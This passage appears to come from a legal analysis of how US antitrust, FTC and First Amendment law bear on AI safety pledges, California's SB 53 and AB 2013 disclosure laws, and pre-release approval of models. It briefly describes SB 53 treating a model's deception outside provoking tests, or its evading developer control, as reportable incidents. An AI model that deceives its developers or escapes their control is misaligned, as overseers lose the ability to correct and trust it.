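A developer would also struggle to challenge a request on grounds other than free speech. The Administrative Procedure Act normally allows a lawsuit only over a final action with legal consequences, and an informal request usually has none. The developer may not want to sue, either. Just Security argues that the leading companies gain from the partnership because they help write the rules and can keep smaller rivals out. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. The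 government would address much of this concern by publishing the framework and promising not to penalize anyone who declines to take part.

### How a public pledge becomes enforceable

A company can be liable for a voluntary safety promise that misleads people, even if no law required the promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission used this power against websites that broke their own privacy policies, long before most states had privacy laws.

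A developer might advertise that an independent auditor checks every frontier model before release, then release one without an audit. The Federal Trade Commission could probably prove deception if customers cared about the audit. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception offense, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

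State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and so can some private plaintiffs. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California activist sued over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, so the state could punish them if they were misleading. Nike settled after the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide the case. California voters later limited such suits to people who have lost money or property. A subscriber might meet that requirement by showing that a developer's safety promise persuaded them to pay.

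The Joint Commitment is so general that it would be difficult to enforce in this way. A court can't easily decide whether internal controls were good enough, or whether "should" is a promise. A developer can also change its policy openly before breaking it, as Anthropic did in February. Enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, and a legislature that wants a specific precaution would do better to require it.

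Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Federal securities law can make a company liable to investors for a materially false statement in its registration documents, even if nobody intended to deceive them.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, is an obstacle to a contract between two developers to test carefully, even if both would be better off doing so. The section prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade," which courts interpret as agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Violations can be crimes, and injured customers can recover three times their losses.

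Courts treat a few kinds of agreement among competitors as automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Courts do not normally count public safety as a benefit in itself.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense for a restriction on price competition. The society's ethics code prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Justice John Paul Stevens called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." He reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition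 is good for the public, and that an industry could not override that decision.

Courts have good reason to distrust companies that claim to restrain themselves for the public's benefit, although this distrust seems harsh if competition really is making people less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. If the accusation was true, their cooperation delayed a technology that protected the public.

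Developers can still share information about attacks. The federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information should not raise antitrust concerns. Developers can also create common tests, as long as each company decides for itself what to do with the results. An agreement to pause training for six months or cap the computing power of new models would be much riskier legally, because it limits what the companies offer customers. The legal risk of a promise not to release any model that fails a shared test falls between the two. A court would ask whether the test measured real danger and whether a smaller rival had a fair chance to pass it.

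A White House invitation would not protect the signatories of the Joint Commitment from antitrust liability if they agreed on release dates at their regular meetings. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their program to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

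### The subscribers' suit

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly said they agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country.

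The plaintiffs say that an agreement to progress more slowly makes their subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several labs described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

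The legal theory is plausible because companies can compete on the speed of innovation as well as on price, but the facts look weaker. Plaintiffs in such a case need evidence that the companies made a commitment to one another, and public support for an idea is not necessarily a commitment. None of the reported statements set a date, a speed or a limit on any model. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement caused some company to slow down and that subscribers lost something as a result.

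Amodei's essay may help the defense. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least" enabled talks among the labs. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver covering those talks, which suggests he did not think the companies had a deal yet. Altman argued that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

OpenAI and Anthropic are each right about different kinds of work. OpenAI doesn't need a waiver to test its own models, fix its security or share information about an attack. Anthropic would need legal protection for a joint slowdown, though a waiver from the executive branch alone would not be enough. The Justice Department can issue a letter saying it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing and would not have prevented this case.

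No ruling in the case had appeared by early December. The companies would normally first ask the judge to dismiss it for lack of facts suggesting an agreement.

### Four legal shelters

Developers that want to act together can look for protection in four places.

| Shelter | What it protects | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Binding government rule | Each company's obedience to the same requirement | A legislature or agency must have the power to make the rule |
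| State-action immunity | Anticompetitive conduct that a state clearly authorizes and actively supervises | A state can't leave the decisions to the companies |
| Right to petition | Joint lobbying for a law, even one that hurts rivals | It doesn't cover a private agreement to act before the law passes |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Developing and carrying out an approved voluntary agreement | It needs a defense purpose and a willing administration |

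A binding rule gives developers the safest protection from antitrust liability, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a city's rent ceiling against an antitrust challenge because landlords had to follow the ceiling but had not agreed on it. A binding rule also covers developers that would not join a voluntary agreement.

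State-action immunity comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which the Supreme Court let California run a program that limited the sale of raisins to keep prices up. But a state can't give an industry immunity just by permitting it to restrain competition. North Carolina let a board made up mostly of practicing dentists regulate dentistry, and the board told teeth whiteners who weren't dentists to stop. In 2015 the Court denied the board immunity because no state official had supervised that decision. California could protect a joint slowdown by AI developers only if state officials reviewed the terms and could reject them, and it might then be simpler for the state to write the rule itself.

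In 1961, the Supreme Court relied on the right to petition in holding that railroads did not violate antitrust law by running a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. Under the same principle, all the leading developers could jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause. The protection is weaker when companies lobby a private standards body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Court held that they had no antitrust immunity, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. Developers that packed an AI standards committee to exclude a rival's safety method would also lack immunity.

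Section 708 comes closest to the waiver Amodei requested. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, officials can invite companies to draft a voluntary agreement. The meetings require public notice, a government chair and a full transcript. The attorney general must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including claims by private plaintiffs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and other medical goods during the pandemic.

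An agreement to share test results and respond jointly to AI-enabled attacks on power grids should qualify for antitrust protection under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, since the Act's definition of national defense includes critical infrastructure. A general slowdown would be harder to justify because the attorney general would have to explain why joint testing was not enough. The protection would continue even if the Act's temporary powers lapsed. But section 708 only protects companies that cooperate and can't make a developer join or stay. A developer that refused could take the lead while the others delayed.

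## Duties to publish safety information

A state that doubts developers will keep their voluntary promises can require them to publish what they do about safety. California did this in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Publishing a document costs a developer less than meeting most other safety conditions, but it raises a First Amendment problem that a rule about securing server rooms does not. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, and a duty to publish compels a company to speak.

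In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die," on his license plates. The right not to speak also covers statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had gone to charity, partly because the state could publish the figures itself.

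A law that requires a speaker to cover a particular subject regulates the content of speech, so a court normally starts from strict scrutiny. Requirements to publish ingredient lists and drug warnings might not pass that test. They survive because courts give less protection to commercial speech, which at its core is speech that offers something for sale.

### Two easier tests for commercial speech

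New York once banned electric utilities from advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court set out a form of intermediate scrutiny for restrictions on commercial speech. If the speech concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading, the government must show that its interest is substantial, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. New York's interest in saving energy was substantial, and the ban directly advanced it. But the Court struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for devices that would have saved energy.

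*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a test that is easier for the government to meet, and most disclosure laws pass it. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he left out that they would still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this, because a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own terms. Under *Zauderer*, the required statement must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and the duty to make it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

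A judge therefore has to decide whether a required statement is commercial speech and, if so, whether *Zauderer* or the stricter test of *Central Hudson* applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts now disagree about both questions. A nutrition label doesn't propose a sale, so judges often ask instead whether the information bears on a purchase someone might make. Many appeals courts apply *Zauderer* to any factual disclosure about a product, but a minority of judges would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements, like the one Ohio required in that case.

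### How the lenient route narrowed

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law about pregnancy centers that opposed abortion. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five justices refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court also blocked a requirement that unlicensed centers disclose that they had no license, even though this was a fact about the centers themselves. California had not shown that anyone was confused, and an advertisement in Los Angeles could need the notice in 13 languages.

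Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court was not questioning the legality of long-accepted health and safety warnings or of purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A government defending an AI safety law would quote that passage early in its argument.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, at first read *NIFLA* narrowly. In 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, because the notice did not make shops take sides in a heated political fight, even though people disagreed about the danger. But in 2023 the court rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. Scientific disagreement could now make a warning controversial, which seriously complicates any law about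 AI catastrophes.

Two decisions in 2024 went further by holding that required reports were not commercial speech. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law about children's safety online. Before offering a feature that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on whether it might expose them to harmful content, and a plan to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to give opinions and in effect recruited them to censor other people's speech. California could have used less restrictive methods, such as encouraging voluntary content filters. The court kept the reporting duty blocked but sent the rest of the statute back for reconsideration. The Supreme Court had just clarified what a challenger must show to defeat a whole law, as *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District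 of California, recounts. A developer that challenged all of SB 53 at once would have to meet the same standard.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the social network X challenged a California requirement that platforms report how they handle hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar material. The Ninth Circuit thought a state could probably require a platform to disclose its existing terms of service. But California required platforms to explain their policies in categories the state had chosen, which would reveal their views on divisive political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny again and ruled for X.

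### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) brought the first major free-speech challenge to an AI transparency law, California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any generative AI system that Californians can use. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no exemption for small companies.

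The summary must address twelve topics, including where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The developer must also describe how the data serves the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. It does not have to release the data itself.

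xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement against it while the case continued. It also brought a trade-secret claim and argued that the law was too vague. On speech, it argued that a training-data summary proposes no sale and so can't be commercial. It added that California was trying to influence what models say by exposing data that the state considered biased.

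On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to enjoin California's AI training disclosure law. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because the training data summaries it requires help people choose between models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had used certain medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts the order. The remark about biased data came from a labor group that supported the bill, and the statute does not regulate what developers' models may say.

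Bernal was inclined to think the summaries met *Zauderer*, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. The case was closer under that test, and he did not yet decide whether high-level summaries are useful enough to consumers or whether California had asked for more than it needed. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it would probably win.

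His choice of test is open to doubt. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, points out that the Ninth Circuit held in the Berkeley phone case that *Zauderer* also covers disclosure rules with aims other than preventing deception. The group calls a data summary the equivalent of an ingredient label and notes that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. Its claim that there is no controversy about why developers clean data is less convincing, because a developer that removed material for its political slant would have to disclose a reason that many people would find controversial.

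On appeal, xAI asked for strict scrutiny. It also tried to distinguish *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain price increases to a state agency. xAI argued that reporting to a government differs from publishing on a website. California called its law "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

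Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no decision as of November 28, so developers still have to publish the summaries. The judges are deciding only whether to block the law for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

The legal test a court applies could matter more than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling applying strict scrutiny would endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis to sue and delay new rules. A ruling based only on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten other laws less.

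### The climate reporting decision

Nine days before the xAI argument, a different Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The court's published opinions bind later three-judge panels, so the judges in xAI's case will have to follow *Sanchez* or distinguish it.

Business groups had challenged two California laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. These include emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1), from producing the power and heat it buys (Scope 2), and from the rest of its value chain, such as its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of its products (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. A trial judge had refused to block either law.

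Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's majority opinion for the Ninth Circuit allowed Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions reporting under SB 253 to continue. Companies report measured facts about their own operations, which investors can use to judge their prospects. Nguyen compared the figures to "product warnings in capital markets," according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Nguyen applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied, and she credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

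California also argued that the reports would counter misleading environmental claims. The judges rejected this argument because they found too little evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026).

The majority considered Scope 3 reports noncommercial because they concern what other businesses do, so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and neither method would be accurate enough to justify the duty. The state could instead publish its own estimates or encourage voluntary reports. California had also offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

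SB 261 would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. It failed because Nguyen treated these as subjective judgments on a contested political subject, a reason that matters more for AI. She thought the state could pursue its aims by encouraging voluntary disclosure or by regulating emissions directly.

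Because Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part, WilmerHale expected a request for rehearing, due around November 23, and thought the Supreme Court might become involved. The trial judge must now decide whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 provision. If not, the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed could be blocked too. Like Bernal's order, the Ninth Circuit's decision concerns a preliminary injunction, so both sides can still present more evidence.

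### Sorting the duties in SB 53

SB 53 contains four main reporting duties, and these rulings would probably affect them differently. No court has ruled on how they apply to these duties, so the last column of the table is a forecast.

| Duty in SB 53 | What the developer must supply | Closest ruling | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Facts about a model it is releasing | Scope 1 and 2 emissions in *Sanchez* | Should survive |
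| Safety framework | Its own safety policies, on topics the state chose | Existing terms of service in *X Corp.* | Probably survives, though the part on danger thresholds is weaker |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Test results mixed with forecasts | Climate-risk reports in *Sanchez* | Test results should survive, but forecasts are in doubt |
| Incident report | An account of a recent event, sent only to the state | Drug-price reports in *Stolfi* | Should survive unless the Supreme Court changes the rule |

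The transparency report resembles an ordinary product label. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Only the intended uses require any judgment, and in stating them the developer is describing its own plans for its product.

A large developer's safety framework resembles the plan in the FRONTIER Act. It covers danger thresholds, safeguards, model weight security and incident response. Several leading developers published such policies before any law required them. The framework mostly describes to customers how a company manages its product, and the *X Corp.* judges suggested that existing policies may count as commercial speech.

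A developer would argue that the state chose the topics and defined catastrophic risk, as California had chosen the categories in *X Corp.* The definition covers the risk of a model evading its developer's control and contributing to mass deaths. Some experts think this could happen soon and others consider it far-fetched, but even a skeptical company must describe how it would measure the danger. California has the better argument overall, because the developer sets its own thresholds and can write that it considers the danger remote. If a judge disagreed, the sections on cybersecurity and incident response would be the easiest to save.

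The risk summaries are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Large developers must include them in the transparency report, along with the assessment results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that reports its model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks in an outside laboratory's test is disclosing a past fact about a product, like a measured emission. But saying that the model would not give terrorists meaningful help with a biological weapon means predicting what strangers will do, which looks more like the climate-risk report.

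California could distinguish *NetChoice* because preventing a cyberattack does not involve deciding which lawful speech children may see. That distinction is less useful after *Sanchez*, where SB 261 failed because it required contested judgments, even though it did not ask companies to censor anyone.

A model's dangerous abilities are features of the product itself, whereas the climate-risk reports concerned politics, lawsuits and reputation. A warning can still be commercial speech when the danger depends on what customers do with the product. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit used *Zauderer* to uphold a county rule requiring gun shops to hand out suicide-prevention pamphlets. SB 53 also lets each developer write its own conclusion, whereas the glyphosate rule required a warning that the maker considered false.

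If a court applied strict scrutiny to the risk summaries anyway, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest. California would have more trouble showing that it had to require publication. SB 53 already has large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so a judge could ask why they can't submit the other summaries the same way. The state would answer that customers and independent researchers can't check confidential summaries.

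Intermediate scrutiny would be easier to pass, though California would still want evidence that publication has an effect. The state had emissions studies in *Sanchez*, but it has no comparable count of AI disasters that disclosure prevented. It would have to rely on examples of developers improving their safeguards after outsiders criticized a published report.

### Confidential reports to the state

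In an incident report, the developer gives the date, describes the event briefly and plainly, explains why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and says whether it involved internal use of a model. California exempts the report from its public records law, but officials may share it with other parts of government and will publish anonymous totals.

Courts have reasons to be more lenient with required reports to the government than with required public disclosures. A developer reporting to the government doesn't have to deliver the state's message to its customers or publicly argue against its own views. Officials also need the facts promptly to warn potential victims, much as they need accident reports from airlines and drugmakers. xAI made a similar distinction in its appeal, which would help California defend the part of SB 53 that requires these reports.

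However, confidentiality does not fully protect a reporting duty from a First Amendment challenge. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the children's safety reports in *NetChoice*, even though they were confidential and businesses had to give them to the attorney general only on request. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, although the state had promised to keep them private. The Court was protecting people's freedom to join groups, which an AI incident report rarely affects. The factual content of SB 53's incident reports is therefore a stronger defense than their confidentiality.

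Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 counts some deception by a model as an incident, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This type of incident calls for more judgment than others, because deciding whether the risk is materially higher requires an opinion. A state worried about the First Amendment could assess the risk itself and require developers only to report every deception outside such tests, though it would receive many trivial reports.

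The Supreme Court may soon reconsider how much protection reports to an agency receive. Drugmakers have asked it to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. They ask whether intermediate scrutiny is enough when a "government reporting requirement" aims to correct an imbalance of information about a product (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). xAI filed a brief in the case in March. On June 22 the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does in only about a dozen cases each term (Morgan, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, 2026).

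A ruling for the drugmakers would not necessarily endanger incident reporting. Oregon requires drugmakers to explain all the major factors behind a price increase and generally posts the reports online. A confidential notice that someone has stolen a model's weights is much narrower. But if the justices said that every required report to an agency deserves strict scrutiny, ordinary accident reporting would be at risk well beyond AI.

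### Where the power to demand information should end

The strongest argument against these laws, and the one behind Judge Forrest's question, is that consumers might like to know almost anything about a company, so their curiosity sets no limit on what a state can demand. Morgan, of the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the Oregon law, argues that politicians like disclosure requirements because companies bear the cost and the trade-offs stay hidden. He cites xAI's warning that if states can demand whatever consumers find interesting, any unpopular industry could face similar demands. SB 53 adds to the burden by punishing materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer might still remove every useful prediction from a report.

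Supporters reply that companies hold information the public can't get any other way. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, normally opposes government control of expression, but its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review when a law gives people accurate information about a commercial product. The First Amendment protects commercial speech partly because customers have an interest in receiving that information. Supporters could add that disclosure requirements leave a developer free to release its model. If judges reject these requirements because a state could regulate the danger directly, as the *Sanchez* majority suggested for climate risk, developers may win their speech cases and face mandatory safeguards instead.

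California could answer Forrest by requiring developers to disclose only information about their own products that bears on serious physical harm or major property damage, not information that merely interests consumers. SB 53 already stays close to that limit, but the disclosures about copyright and data cleaning that AB 2013 requires need a different justification.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For risk summaries, a law could require the developer to publish which tests were run, who ran them, the model version tested and the results. Outside experts could then draw their own conclusions. Some information would be lost, because the developer often understands its model best and its private prediction may be more useful than the test scores. Publishing detailed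 results of a weapons-related test could also help an attacker, so even a factual report would need redactions.

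## Approval before release and the rule against prior restraint

A disclosure law requires a developer to disclose information but lets it release its model, while an approval law blocks the release until an official agrees. If releasing a model is speech, an approval law requires a license to speak, which American judges distrust more than almost any other restriction on speech. This distrust is older than the Constitution and goes back to the centuries when English printers needed official permission to publish.

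Whether a release is speech depends partly on what the developer releases. This may include source code, weights, paid access to a model's answers, or a paper describing its researchers' methods.

### Source code

Most of the law on code comes from a dispute over encryption. As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method and wrote it up as a paper and in source code, the text that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed an export license for it. The rules treated posting the code on the internet as an export because foreigners might see it.

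Two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose protection because it can also run a computer. Judge Thomas Nelson wrote in dissent that most people want encryption code as a tool and have no interest in discussing it.

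The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion less than five months later, in a one-paragraph order agreeing to rehear the case with a larger panel (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its encryption rules, and the larger panel never ruled. Fletcher's reasoning is not binding on any court, though lawyers still cite it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but said an electronic copy might need a license. The court also held that judges should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, and added that the government must show that the harms it fears are real.

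*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how that weighing can favor the government. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down. Intermediate scrutiny was enough because Congress had targeted the program's function rather than the information it conveyed.

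### Weights

Mark and Scher think weights deserve less protection than code because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates source code. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* said in a footnote that it had no opinion on object code because the case did not involve any, although Mark and Scher say the judges declined to protect it.

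The format of weights shouldn't determine whether the First Amendment protects publishing them. The judges in *Corley* observed that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. A better test is whether publishing the weights communicates something to somebody. Sometimes it does, since researchers study published weights to learn how models work, but most people who download them just want to run the model.

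Even if weights are not speech, a developer could also argue that restricting them restricts speech, just as a ban on printing presses plainly would, though a press itself expresses nothing. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell on a few large newspapers. The government could answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The closure had nothing to do with the books, so the First Amendment did not apply. The government would be in a similar position if it refused approval because a developer's weights were easy to steal.

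### What a model writes

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to prefer some answers to others. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that the same First Amendment protection applies when a company leaves the choices to an AI system, and the majority did not resolve the question.

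The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her teenage son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, and the case later settled, according to TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). Conway said only that she was not prepared to call AI output speech at that stage, though people sometimes cite the ruling as a holding that it is not speech. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed either point.

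Scholars disagree about whose speech an AI system's output would be. Some attribute it to the programmers, the company or even the system itself. Salib, a law professor, argues that it is nobody's speech because no person uses it to communicate a message.

Courts may not need to identify a speaker, because readers have rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before they could receive foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the readers' rights, not the foreign authors'. Courts will probably protect ordinary chatbot answers on similar grounds.

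That reasoning is weaker for instructions that nobody reads for their ideas. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller had advised them to follow the signals mechanically. The court held that these signals were not protected speech because the customer was only a link between the program and the trade. This argument seems to apply more strongly to an AI agent that breaks into a network, since it doesn't need a person to carry out its instructions.

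### Direct bans on publication

Mark and Scher divide prior restraints into two kinds. A "classic" restraint forbids a publication outright, and an "administrative" restraint requires a permit first.

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) is the leading case on outright bans. A Minnesota judge had used a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" papers to shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the law five to four. Officials could sue over false stories after publication, but the state could not stop the paper from publishing. Chief Justice Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

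In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost 6–3. Mark and Scher take their test for a classic restraint from this case. Under that test, publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Those words come from a concurring opinion that only two justices signed. In its own short opinion, the Court said that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it. Later judges have often used the concurrence's wording anyway, so a government should expect to have to meet that test.

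The government did once obtain a prior restraint, which lasted about six months. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article because he thought it might help another country build the bomb sooner. That September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

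### Permits

Permit systems face a less strict test. Maryland once required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore theater, was convicted of showing a film without submitting it, even though the state admitted it would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the process was too slow and put the burden of challenging a ban on the exhibitor. Under the ruling, a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove that it is not protected speech. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and last for a fixed period, and the final ruling must come quickly.

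The export rules in *Bernstein* failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide on a license, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the president. They could refuse for any reason of national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 had similar faults, since it set no criteria and gave no date for a decision. If a judge had treated Fable 5 as expression, the letter would probably have failed the test too.

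In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the commentator thezvi applied the term "prior restraint" to an earlier White House order that Anthropic not expand access to Mythos. An informal order can be worse than a licensing requirement in one respect, because there is no application for an official to decide or a judge to review.

The Supreme Court relaxed the rules for some permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and a group that held rallies for legalizing marijuana objected. Because the permit system did not depend on what anyone planned to say, the city did not have to go to court to defend each refusal. The Court still required adequate standards for officials and effective review by a judge. Chicago had listed thirteen grounds for refusal and had to decide within 28 days. Mark and Scher therefore go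 too far in concluding that such content-neutral permits need no procedural safeguards.

A developer would want *Freedman* to apply, and the government would prefer *Thomas*. The government has a good case for *Thomas* when it tests whether a company can secure its weights or shut down a runaway AI agent. Its case is weaker when it tests whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, because officials have to read the answer to decide whether the model passes.

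### TikTok and the government's security interest

*TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the closest recent case. Congress had barred companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law a week after hearing arguments.

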